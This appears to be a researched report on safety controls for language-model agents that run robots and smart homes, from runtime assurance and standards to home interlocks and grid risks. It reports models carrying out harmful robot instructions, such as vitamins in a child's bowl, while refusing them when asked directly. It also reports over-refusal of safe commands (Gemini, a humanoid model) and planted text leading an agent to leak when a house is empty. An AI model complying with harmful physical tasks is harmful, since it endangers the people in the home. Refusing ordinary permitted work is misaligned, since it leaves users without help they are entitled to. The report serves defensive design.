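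Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this loss of working space on mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system has several backup controllers and works out the safe region for the current conditions while the robot runs. It remained safe when they introduced faults. The main alternative to switching is a safety filter, which adjusts each command as little as possible, but they point out that it can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands.

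If a sensor fails, the monitor can't make a useful prediction. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a single check on a real humanoid robot, in which someone disconnected the camera during a conversation and the robot withheld movement. Withholding movement is the right default for a robot standing on a floor, but not for one in the air.

### When stopping is the dangerous act

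In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. During the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

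That system is an example of runtime assurance with a human as the primary controller. Its safe response was a manoeuvre, because an aircraft can't stop in the air. More ordinary machines can't always stop safely either.

| System | What cutting the power does | Safer response | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 20 metres up | It falls and lands at about 70 km/h | Hover, then land somewhere clear | Motors, battery and position sensors |
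| Car on a motorway | It coasts to a halt in front of other traffic | Slow down and pull onto the shoulder | Steering, brakes and cameras |
| Chemical reactor that produces heat | The cooling pump stops and the temperature can run away | Shut off the ingredients and keep cooling | Pump and its power supply |
| Arm holding a heavy pan | The arm may sag or the gripper may open | Hold still, then lower the pan | Arm brakes and gripper |

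A drone can be safely left alone only on the ground, because a hovering drone eventually runs out of battery. A safe state for this kind of machine therefore has to include a controller that keeps running and a route to somewhere the machine can switch off.

Engineers can build part of that route into the hardware. When the power fails, springs can close the valve that feeds a reactor and open the one that cools it. But the designer has to know in advance which position is safe for each valve, and that can change with what is in the reactor.

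If an owner revokes the access of an agent that is flying a drone, the autopilot should take over and land the drone. If the agent were the only controller, revoking its access would leave the drone uncontrolled, like the F-16 with its unconscious pilot. An access token that expired in mid-flight would have the same effect, so the platform should check that the token will outlast a motion before it accepts the command.

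For cars, the safe response depends on the surrounding traffic. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of security research, describes SanDRA, a system that calculates the positions a car could reach after each manoeuvre a language model proposes. SanDRA allows only manoeuvres that stay within provably safe bounds.

### What standards and governments ask for

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. One part is for manufacturers and the other is for companies that install robots. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), the revision clarifies the requirements for safety functions and adds the rules for robots that work beside people, which used to be in a separate document. At the time, the United States and Canada were preparing their own versions.

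ANSI, the US standards institute, adds that the manufacturers' part now covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, and sorts robots into two classes with different requirements. IDEC, which sells industrial safety equipment, explains that the classes depend on a robot's mass, force and top speed. It also lists a "single point-of-control" clause, under which only one source can start the robot at a time. An agent elsewhere shouldn't be able to move an arm while a technician beside it has control.

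These rules don't apply straightforwardly to a home robot. Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) lists underwater, military and airborne uses among the exclusions from the installers' part. ISO (2025) also appears to exclude places open to the public. A different standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, and its current edition dates from 2014, before anyone used a language model to direct one.

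Governments have been more direct about language models in industrial plant. On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes, such as those in a dam or a water plant. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved, because problems can grow before staff notice them.

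The agencies also ask operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control, and to plan for the new ways an AI system can fail. They recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network, which is a stricter version of read-only access. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies note that current AI standards mostly concern office systems.

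Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives an example of limits for a water plant. The agent may keep the reservoir between two levels, must never exceed a set pressure, and has to ask a person about anything else. These limits are close to the range rules that a household could use. Kolhe also suggests credentials that last 5 to 60 minutes for physical operations. He works for Okta, which sells the kind of software that would enforce such limits.

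### Tests of robots directed by language models

A robot can stay within every speed and position limit and still do something harmful. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, gave GPT-6 Astra control of a small arm whose software capped its speed and kept it inside a set area. Grover told the model to put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter and a knife in a toy basket, with five attempts at each task.

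Astra attempted all 15 instructions. It completed three with the vitamins and one with the chocolate, and failed at the other 11 because the arm handled the objects badly. The speed limit worked each time, but placing a tablet gently in a snack bowl does not make it less dangerous to a child.

Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless ones, such as putting gummy snacks in the bowl. The robot's normal control loop did not include this check. Adding it as a model call before the first motion would take little extra compute, since each trial already used about 31 calls. But Grover ran the check on recorded images, not in a live loop, and with 15 trials the true refusal rate could be as low as 80%.

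Grover also reports results from RoboHarm, a larger hardware test in which Astra refused 2 of 100 harmful instructions and carried out 60. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models received 270 harmful instructions for a simulated care robot and complied with 54.4% on average. The study suggests that models refuse less reliably when they have to answer with commands instead of sentences. That would help explain Grover's result, although Grover didn't test this by varying the control loop.

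Mistakes can be as serious as harmful instructions. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. In simulation, the software had rejected positions outside the permitted area but didn't guarantee a collision-free path, and Astra once knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. Astra still ranked above all 40 publicly listed robot control systems on the simulation benchmark, with an average success rate of 22%.

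*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for two separate gates that the robot's main software can't bypass. One approves or rejects the task, and the other checks each movement.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which checks commands before a robot carries them out. A language model lists the possible hazards in a command, and fixed rules then accept it, reject it or ask the user for missing information. The researchers compared SafeGate with two other safety systems and with two language models that judged the commands directly, in a test that included 83 safe commands and 100 unsafe ones.

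| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |

Gemini was safe mostly because it accepted almost no commands. In the humanoid study, one model likewise broke no safety rules but refused 62% of all commands. A family that gave SafeGate ten safe commands a day would get about five unnecessary refusals or questions a week, compared with about 62 from Gemini.

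SafeGate's record of no failures in 100 commands is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Its developers compiled the test commands and wrote the first set of hazard rules. The comparison covered only the decision to start a task, and the results on a real robot were descriptive.

RoboGuard did much better in its own developers' tests. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the unsafe plans produced by deliberate attacks, on both simulated and real robots, and refused no safe tasks. The results probably differ because the researchers tested different hazards. Ravichandran and colleagues concentrated on dangers such as driving into a person, whereas Obi and colleagues' simulations also included commands that lacked important information, such as "bring the bottle" when nobody had said what was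 in it. Ravichandran and colleagues also warn that RoboGuard needs an accurate map of the robot's surroundings, because it can't stop the robot from hitting a person the map doesn't show.

SafeGate also has a feature similar to an emergency stop. After a rule violation during a task, its monitor halts the robot and rejects every later action, so the agent can't find a different route to the same result.

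### What could move into the home

The cheapest practice for homes to copy is falling back to ordinary automation. If a hub hears nothing from an agent for 30 minutes, it could return the heating to its usual schedule. This would also reset the thermostat after the owner revokes the agent's access. The household would need a schedule and a platform that supports the timer, but no new hardware. A harmful agent could keep sending messages to prevent the fallback, so the owner would still need to limit the temperatures it can set.

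An owner could also set up a simple form of runtime assurance by putting a plug-in thermostat, which costs perhaps $20, between a smart plug and a fan heater and setting it to 23 °C. Even if the agent left the plug on for a whole weekend, the heater would stop whenever the room reached 23 °C. The thermostat has its own sensor and accepts no commands over the network. It would have to sit out of the heater's warm air to measure the room temperature, and it doesn't reduce the risk from a curtain touching the heater.

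Interlocks cost more because each one needs a sensor in the right place. Garage doors often already have one, a light beam that stops the door from closing on a person. A floor sensor could similarly keep a water valve from opening while the floor is wet. The sensor and motorised valve might cost a hundred dollars or more, and a flat battery could leave the family without water until someone replaced it.

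An emergency stop for the agent would help guests and carers, who usually have no account. It could be a wall button that blocks the agent's commands and moves each device to a fallback state until an adult resets the button. The button would be cheap, but somebody would have to choose a fallback for every device. Cutting the electricity instead would also turn off the freezer and any medical equipment. Children would press the button too, which is a reason to make the fallback comfortable enough for an evening.

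Platforms could also copy SafeGate's lasting halt by suspending an agent after three refused attempts to unlock a door. An agent suspended over an honest mistake would also stop running the heating, but this would be a minor inconvenience if the heating could fall back on a schedule.

Verification would be the hardest factory practice to copy at home. A factory can measure how quickly an arm stops, fence off its workspace and train everyone who enters. In a home, the floor may be carpet or wet tile, and a toddler may run in front of the robot. Somebody would have to test the robot under those conditions and repeat the test whenever its brakes, sensors or load changed. The manufacturer is better placed than the family to do that, and would probably add the cost to the robot's price.

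## Which harms pass through all three controls?

A blocklist can stop a single dangerous command that a rate limit would let through, but the harms described here get past both. Revoking access seldom helps, because either nobody notices the harm in time or the person authorized to revoke access is causing it.

### What an agent learns by reading

Suppose a family leaves for a two-week holiday on a Saturday morning. An agent with read-only access could see that the front door locked at 9:12, the thermostat went into eco mode and no light has come on since. It has sent no commands, so a blocklist or a rate limit on commands would not stop it. Limiting how often it reads wouldn't help much, because one or two requests would be enough to get this information.

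The danger depends on where the information goes next. If the agent also handles the owner's email, planted text could cause it to mention the family's return date in a reply to a stranger. Revoking its access afterwards won't recall the reply. Google's *Cloud-to-cloud Release Notes* (2026) describe Home MCP as letting personal agents interact with a home "safely". The ban on unlocking doors supports that description for commands, but a burglar who knows that a house is empty for two weeks can break in without the agent unlocking the door.

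Some facts about a home are much more sensitive than others. *Childproofing the Control Plane* gives a scale that starts with "Kitchen lights are on", moves up to when somebody sleeps in the main bedroom, and ends with the house being empty and the alarm off. It adds that an agent doesn't inherently understand this scale.

A platform's tools could return only the answer to a question instead of the records behind it. They could answer "How many loads of laundry did we do this week?" with a number and "Did I lock up?" with a yes or no. But the platform would have to provide a tool for each kind of question, and an agent trying to find out why the boiler failed overnight would still need the detailed history.

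The lights, the thermostat and the washing machine reveal when people are at home, so hiding the presence sensors isn't enough. Delaying the event history by a day would hide a trip to the cinema, but if people left for a holiday on Saturday, the agent would know by Sunday. A two-week delay would hide the holiday but make the history useless for most repairs.

Searchable text makes the problem worse. Google's developer page *What's new* lists camera history search and event descriptions written by Gemini among the features of its Home APIs. An agent that could search those descriptions might find every departure in two weeks of doorbell footage within seconds, when someone would otherwise have to watch the footage to find a pattern.

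The most effective design is to divide the work between two agents. One reads the home's data but has no access to email, messages or the web, and the other handles email but can't access the home's data. Planted text then can't reach the agent that has the data, and that agent can't send the data to a stranger. Neither agent can handle requests that need both kinds of access, such as turning on the heating when a delayed flight lands, so the owner has to pass on the new arrival time by hand. If the first agent runs in the cloud, the company that runs it still receives the data.

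### Permitted commands with forbidden results

*Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a house where one app starts the robot vacuum when everyone has left. Another app turns on the lights and unlocks the patio door when a sensor detects motion, so that the family can walk in. The vacuum sets off the sensor, and the patio door unlocks with nobody home.

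An agent allowed to start the vacuum could cause the same thing. The platform would refuse an unlock command from the agent, but this command comes from the household's own automation, which the owner has allowed to operate the lock. One start command is well within any rate limit. If the owner disconnects the agent a minute later, the vacuum keeps moving.

Some chains link apps through a shared device. In another of Ozmen and colleagues' examples, one app turns on the lights when there is smoke, and another locks the door when the lights come on. Each app is reasonable on its own, but together they would trap people inside during a fire.

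Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, searched 185 official SmartThings apps for chains in which one app's action could change a physical condition that triggers another app. For example, one app turns on a heater and another opens the windows when the room gets warm, which could let in a burglar. Their software, IoTMon, analyzed each app's code to find its triggers and actions, and used the apps' descriptions to identify seven physical conditions that they sense or change, including temperature, motion and smoke.

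Ding and Hu found 162 chains and rated 37 of them highly risky, based on how far each chain's behaviour departed from what official apps normally do. The total is for a household with all 185 apps installed. Ten of those apps chosen at random would contain about 0.4 chains on average, including about 0.1 highly risky ones. Real households choose apps that suit their devices and routines, so their average could be quite different.

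Analysing code can also find chains that don't happen in practice. For example, an oven might not warm a kitchen enough to make an app open the window. *IoTSafe*, a system that also tested the devices while they were running, found that 39 of 130 potential interactions were real.

Ozmen and colleagues tested their tool, IoTSeer, in a real house with 39 apps, 14 controllable devices and 6 sensors. It found 16 cases in which the apps' physical effects broke a safety policy, and the researchers reproduced all 16 in the house. Earlier methods found only two of them and raised 18 false alarms. The researchers chose the apps themselves, and neither they nor Ding and Hu surveyed ordinary households, so the studies don't show what share of homes has a dangerous chain.

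The owner can easily remove the worst chains by not letting a sensor reading alone unlock a door or open a window. The patio door could also require a family member's phone to be nearby. Someone whose phone battery is dead would then have to use a key, and the platform would have to track phone locations, which would give an agent more sensitive information to read.

A platform could instead treat an automation's action as the agent's own if the agent triggered the automation. This is manageable when a vacuum sets off a motion sensor within seconds, but heat is much slower. If a heater warms a room by 2 °C an hour and an automation opens the window at 26 °C, a room that starts at 20 °C takes three hours to get there. The platform would have to treat every automation that ran in those three hours as possibly triggered by the agent. A motion sensor also can't distinguish a vacuum from a person,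 and Ozmen and colleagues warn that blocking an unlock could be dangerous if the house is on fire.

IoTSeer avoids these guesses by checking a model of the house in advance. It needs about 30 minutes of measurements for each device, or seven hours for the 14 in the test house, and then takes about 21 seconds to check one policy against four interacting apps. The software has to update the model when somebody installs an app or moves a portable heater. Few families would take these measurements themselves, though a platform might be able to collect some of them during normal use.

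### Harmless commands that are dangerous together

On a cold evening, an agent switches on a plug-in heater in a nursery, closes the motorised window and mutes the temperature alert on the parents' phones. All three commands have ordinary uses and might appear on a sensible allowlist. But together they leave the baby in a room that keeps getting warmer, and the parents won't get a warning.

Apps have produced similar combinations without an agent. For *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018), researchers wrote five seemingly useful SmartThings apps and installed them together. One, NightCare, could disable another, BurglarFinder, without the user knowing, so an intruder could break in without triggering an alert. At the time, SmartThings could not detect or handle the conflict.

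An owner can't list every bad combination in advance. Twenty devices form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and if each device has only two settings, the house can be in more than a million states.

Listing a few states that the house must never be in is more practical. IoTGuard, a system built by Celik, Tan and McDaniel, does this. It adds code to apps to collect information while they run, and enforces policies on the resulting device states. Earlier security work had treated devices individually. In the nursery, the rule would forbid having the heater on while the window is shut and the alert is off. The hub would work out the effect of each new command and refuse any that would produce this state, even if the three commands came from three different agents.

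Under that rule, the hub refuses whichever command comes last, which may be the wrong one to refuse. If the heater is on and the alert is already off when it starts to rain, the hub refuses to close the window. If a parent closes the window by hand, the hub has no command to refuse. It would have to turn the heater off itself, which it could do only if the window had a sensor.

*IotSan* (2018) describes a tool that uses model checking, which explores the states a system could reach and looks for unsafe ones. An owner could run a check like this before giving an agent access to a new device, but it would miss any danger that nobody had described as unsafe.

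Most homes would probably benefit more from a simpler rule that extends the block on silencing smoke alarms to anything that warns people. An alert tells parents that a nursery is too warm while the problem is still small, when it could otherwise go unnoticed all night. The drawback is some annoyance, since the owner has to silence a faulty freezer alarm personally, even at two in the morning.

### Routes that bypass the platform

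A smart lock might accept commands from Google Home, Home Assistant, its maker's own app and a keypad. Google's ban covers only commands sent through Google Home. An agent that operates the owner's phone or browser, perhaps to book train tickets, can use the maker's app instead, where its commands appear to come from the owner.

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) argue in *BlackIoT* that an attacker can control an appliance through the phone, tablet, thermostat or voice assistant that operates it, so a household has to protect almost all of its devices. They also cite research in which voice assistants obeyed commands that people can't hear.

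Google is reducing the number of places an owner has to check. According to its release notes for 10 September 2026, users will link other companies' smart-home accounts entirely within the Google Home app, without the older steps in the Search app and Assistant settings. This doesn't affect what an agent can do in the lock maker's app.

The easiest protection is to give the agent its own profile on the phone or computer, without smart-home apps, saved passwords or the email account that receives the lock maker's password resets. Setting this up might take half an hour, but the agent then can't do jobs that need the owner's accounts, such as finding a booking reference in their inbox.

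A limit in the lock itself covers every route. The strictest choice is a lock that reports its state over the network but opens only with a key or at the keypad. An owner who never unlocks the door remotely loses nothing with this lock. For someone who depends on remote unlocking, an app that requires a fingerprint each time, as suggested earlier, is better.

### When the agent does nothing

The three controls limit what an agent does, so they can't help when it fails to act. Suppose an agent looks after the heating while a family is away in January. It misreads the calendar, expects them back in March instead of on Saturday, and leaves the heating off during a hard frost. The platform receives no harmful command to block. The controls can even cause a failure to act, if the agent has reached its rate limit, its access token has expired or nobody answers its request for approval.

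If the hub returns to the usual schedule when it receives no messages from the agent, as suggested earlier, that covers an agent that has stopped working but not one that is still sending messages and has made the wrong decision. A thermostat that keeps the house above 7 °C regardless of the agent covers both. However, heating an empty house to 7 °C uses some fuel, and a pipe in the loft could still freeze because a thermostat in the hall doesn't measure its temperature.

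Alarms need a similar backup. A busy smart home can produce dozens of notifications a day, so an owner may ask the agent to pass on only the important ones. If a pipe bursts at 9 a.m. and leaks 10 litres a minute, 150 litres could escape before an agent that checks every 15 minutes reads the leak sensor. If the agent then dismisses the reading as a fault, 4,800 litres will have escaped by 5 p.m.

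Leak, smoke and carbon monoxide alarms should therefore go straight to people's phones, with the agent receiving only a copy. A leak sensor can also close a motorised valve through a fixed rule that doesn't involve the agent. The owner will get some false alarms that a good agent would have filtered out, but this is reasonable because no model tested on simulated household failures scored 50% or higher.

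A command can also get lost before it reaches the device. *IotSan* covers failures of devices and their connections as well as faulty apps. If the radio message to the boiler never arrives, the agent may tell the owner that the heating is on when it isn't. The platform could check the room temperature an hour later and alert the owner if it hasn't risen. This needs a sensor, and an open window will sometimes trigger the alert.

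UK rules require electric-car chargers to come with preset charging hours. According to BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*, these hours must avoid the weekday peaks, from 8 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 10 p.m., and the owner can override them. The charger must also be able to keep charging without the network that its smart functions depend on. If an owner plugs in the car and the agent then does nothing, the car should still be charged by morning.

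### When the account holder is the threat

Technology-facilitated abuse means using devices or accounts to monitor, harass or control another person. Suppose a couple separates, and the partner who set up the smart home moves out but keeps the account. From another city, they ask an agent to report every visitor, turn off the heating each evening and flash the bedroom lights at three in the morning. The agent does what its user wants, and none of these actions would normally be on a blocklist. A ten-minute cooldown between commands would still allow 49 of them in an eight-hour night.

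The former partner could have done all this through an ordinary app, but they would have had to search the footage themselves and be awake at three in the morning. An agent can check the cameras every 15 minutes for months and describe the other person's routine in a paragraph.

The model might refuse, but even the safest model in the simulated tests described earlier sometimes carried out harmful requests. The abuser also doesn't have to explain the purpose of a request, since "Tell me when someone comes to the door" is a normal thing to ask about one's own house.

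Some protections could work without judging the request. A platform could regularly tell everyone in the home that an agent is connected and what it can see, perhaps through a speaker so that people without accounts would also hear. The platform would have to stop the account holder from turning the announcements off, which would irritate many families who don't need them. The announcements could also make an abuser more suspicious of the person who hears them.

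Platforms could also let anyone in the house remove an absent account holder, for example by holding down a button on the hub for ten seconds. The person who stayed after the separation could then disconnect the former partner and the agent at once. A teenager or a burglar could do the same, so the hub should probably notify the removed person and wait a day before deleting any settings. The button would do little to help someone who still lives with the abuser.

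People should decide for themselves whether to allow recognition of their faces. According to AI Central, a household manager authorises an agent's access to familiar-face data, so a controlling partner can approve the monitoring of everyone else. Asking each adult would be fairer, but guests may have no account, and a manager could create an account in someone else's name and approve the request there.

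### One command in each of 100,000 homes

If agents in 100,000 homes each turn on a 3-kilowatt heater at the same moment, electricity demand rises by 300 megawatts, even though each home has sent only one permitted command. Agents built on the same model might cause this without an attacker by responding to the same cold-weather warning within seconds of each other. An attacker could also try to cause it by planting text on a page that many agents read.

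A power grid has to match supply to demand continuously. When demand jumps, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Controllers raise their output within seconds, but if the frequency falls too far, protective equipment disconnects the generators. Even if the frequency recovers, the extra power may overload a transmission line. The line then disconnects, its power moves to other lines, and some of those may fail too.

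Soltan and colleagues simulated what would happen if an attacker took control of many high-wattage appliances, such as water heaters and air conditioners. In a small grid model, a sudden 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. Much smaller changes overloaded lines in some models of the Polish grid.

| Model of the Polish grid | Change in demand | Lines that failed | Demand left without power |
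|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2004 | 1% rise everywhere | 1 | None |
| Summer 2004 | 10% rise everywhere | 11 | 46% |
| Summer 2008 | 1% rise everywhere, about 210 megawatts | 263 | 86% |
| Summer 2008 | Rises in some places and falls in others, about 80 megawatts in all | 77 | 85% |

The results may differ between the years because more lines were already heavily loaded in 2008. Soltan and colleagues caution that their public data may not match real grids and that they didn't fully model the measures that contain a first failure, so the cascades may be the worst case. An attacker would also need all the appliances to be within one grid's area.

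Huang and colleagues replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, using a model of a North American grid with more than 5,000 junctions. The model included protective equipment, which can, for example, cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. In their simulations, attacks could split the grid or force controlled power cuts, but the protections prevented a blackout in many different cases.

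Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) partly agreed in *MaDIoT 2.0*. On a model of the New England grid, turning on appliances everywhere at once rarely caused a blackout, but an attacker who concentrated the extra demand in a few neighbouring areas where the grid was weak succeeded far more often. Only five or six of the 9,139 possible groups of three areas gave a reasonable chance of success, so a random surge would probably miss them. Agents wouldn't respond at random, though, since a cold snap could lead those in one region to turn on heaters when that region's grid was under strain.

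None of these simulations involved AI agents. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (2023) reports no known cyberattack that had changed demand on a large scale. Route Fifty reported in 2019 that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered such attacks unlikely but thought the risk could grow.

Grid operators can prepare by leaving spare capacity on the lines. Soltan and colleagues later worked out how to schedule generators so that a sudden change in demand wouldn't overload any line. According to Route Fifty, tests on a model of the New England grid found that this kind of scheduling made the grid robust to a 9% rise in demand and increased operating costs by about 6%. Customers with no smart devices would presumably share that cost.

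A random delay is much less disruptive. Under the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, charge points normally wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they respond, and must be capable of waiting up to 1,800. If the 100,000 heaters did the same, demand would rise by about 5 megawatts in the first ten seconds instead of 300. Demand would still rise by the full 300 megawatts within ten minutes, so the delay gives generators time to adjust but doesn't relieve an overloaded line. The average five-minute wait hardly matters for a car that charges overnight, and would be a minor irritation for a person in a cold room.

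The platform could also cap the change in power demand across all its homes. If it let agents add at most 10 megawatts a minute, it would accept about 3,300 heaters a minute, and the last household would wait half an hour. It should count increases and decreases separately, because they nearly cancelled out in the last row of the table. But the platform doesn't always know what an owner has plugged into a smart plug, and homes that run Home Assistant on their own computer have no central service that could count their commands.

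In March 2026, the UK government was planning to regulate companies that control this much load. *Large load controllers*, a policy paper, proposes extending existing cybersecurity rules to organisations that manage 300 megawatts or more through smart energy appliances. The threshold applies to the total load an organisation controls, according to the government's consultation on the security requirements. A company with 99,000 of the heaters would control 297 megawatts and fall just below the threshold, but several such companies could receive the same surge of commands. It's also unclear whether the rules would cover the developer of a general-purpose agent, since each household decides whether to connect the agent to a heater.
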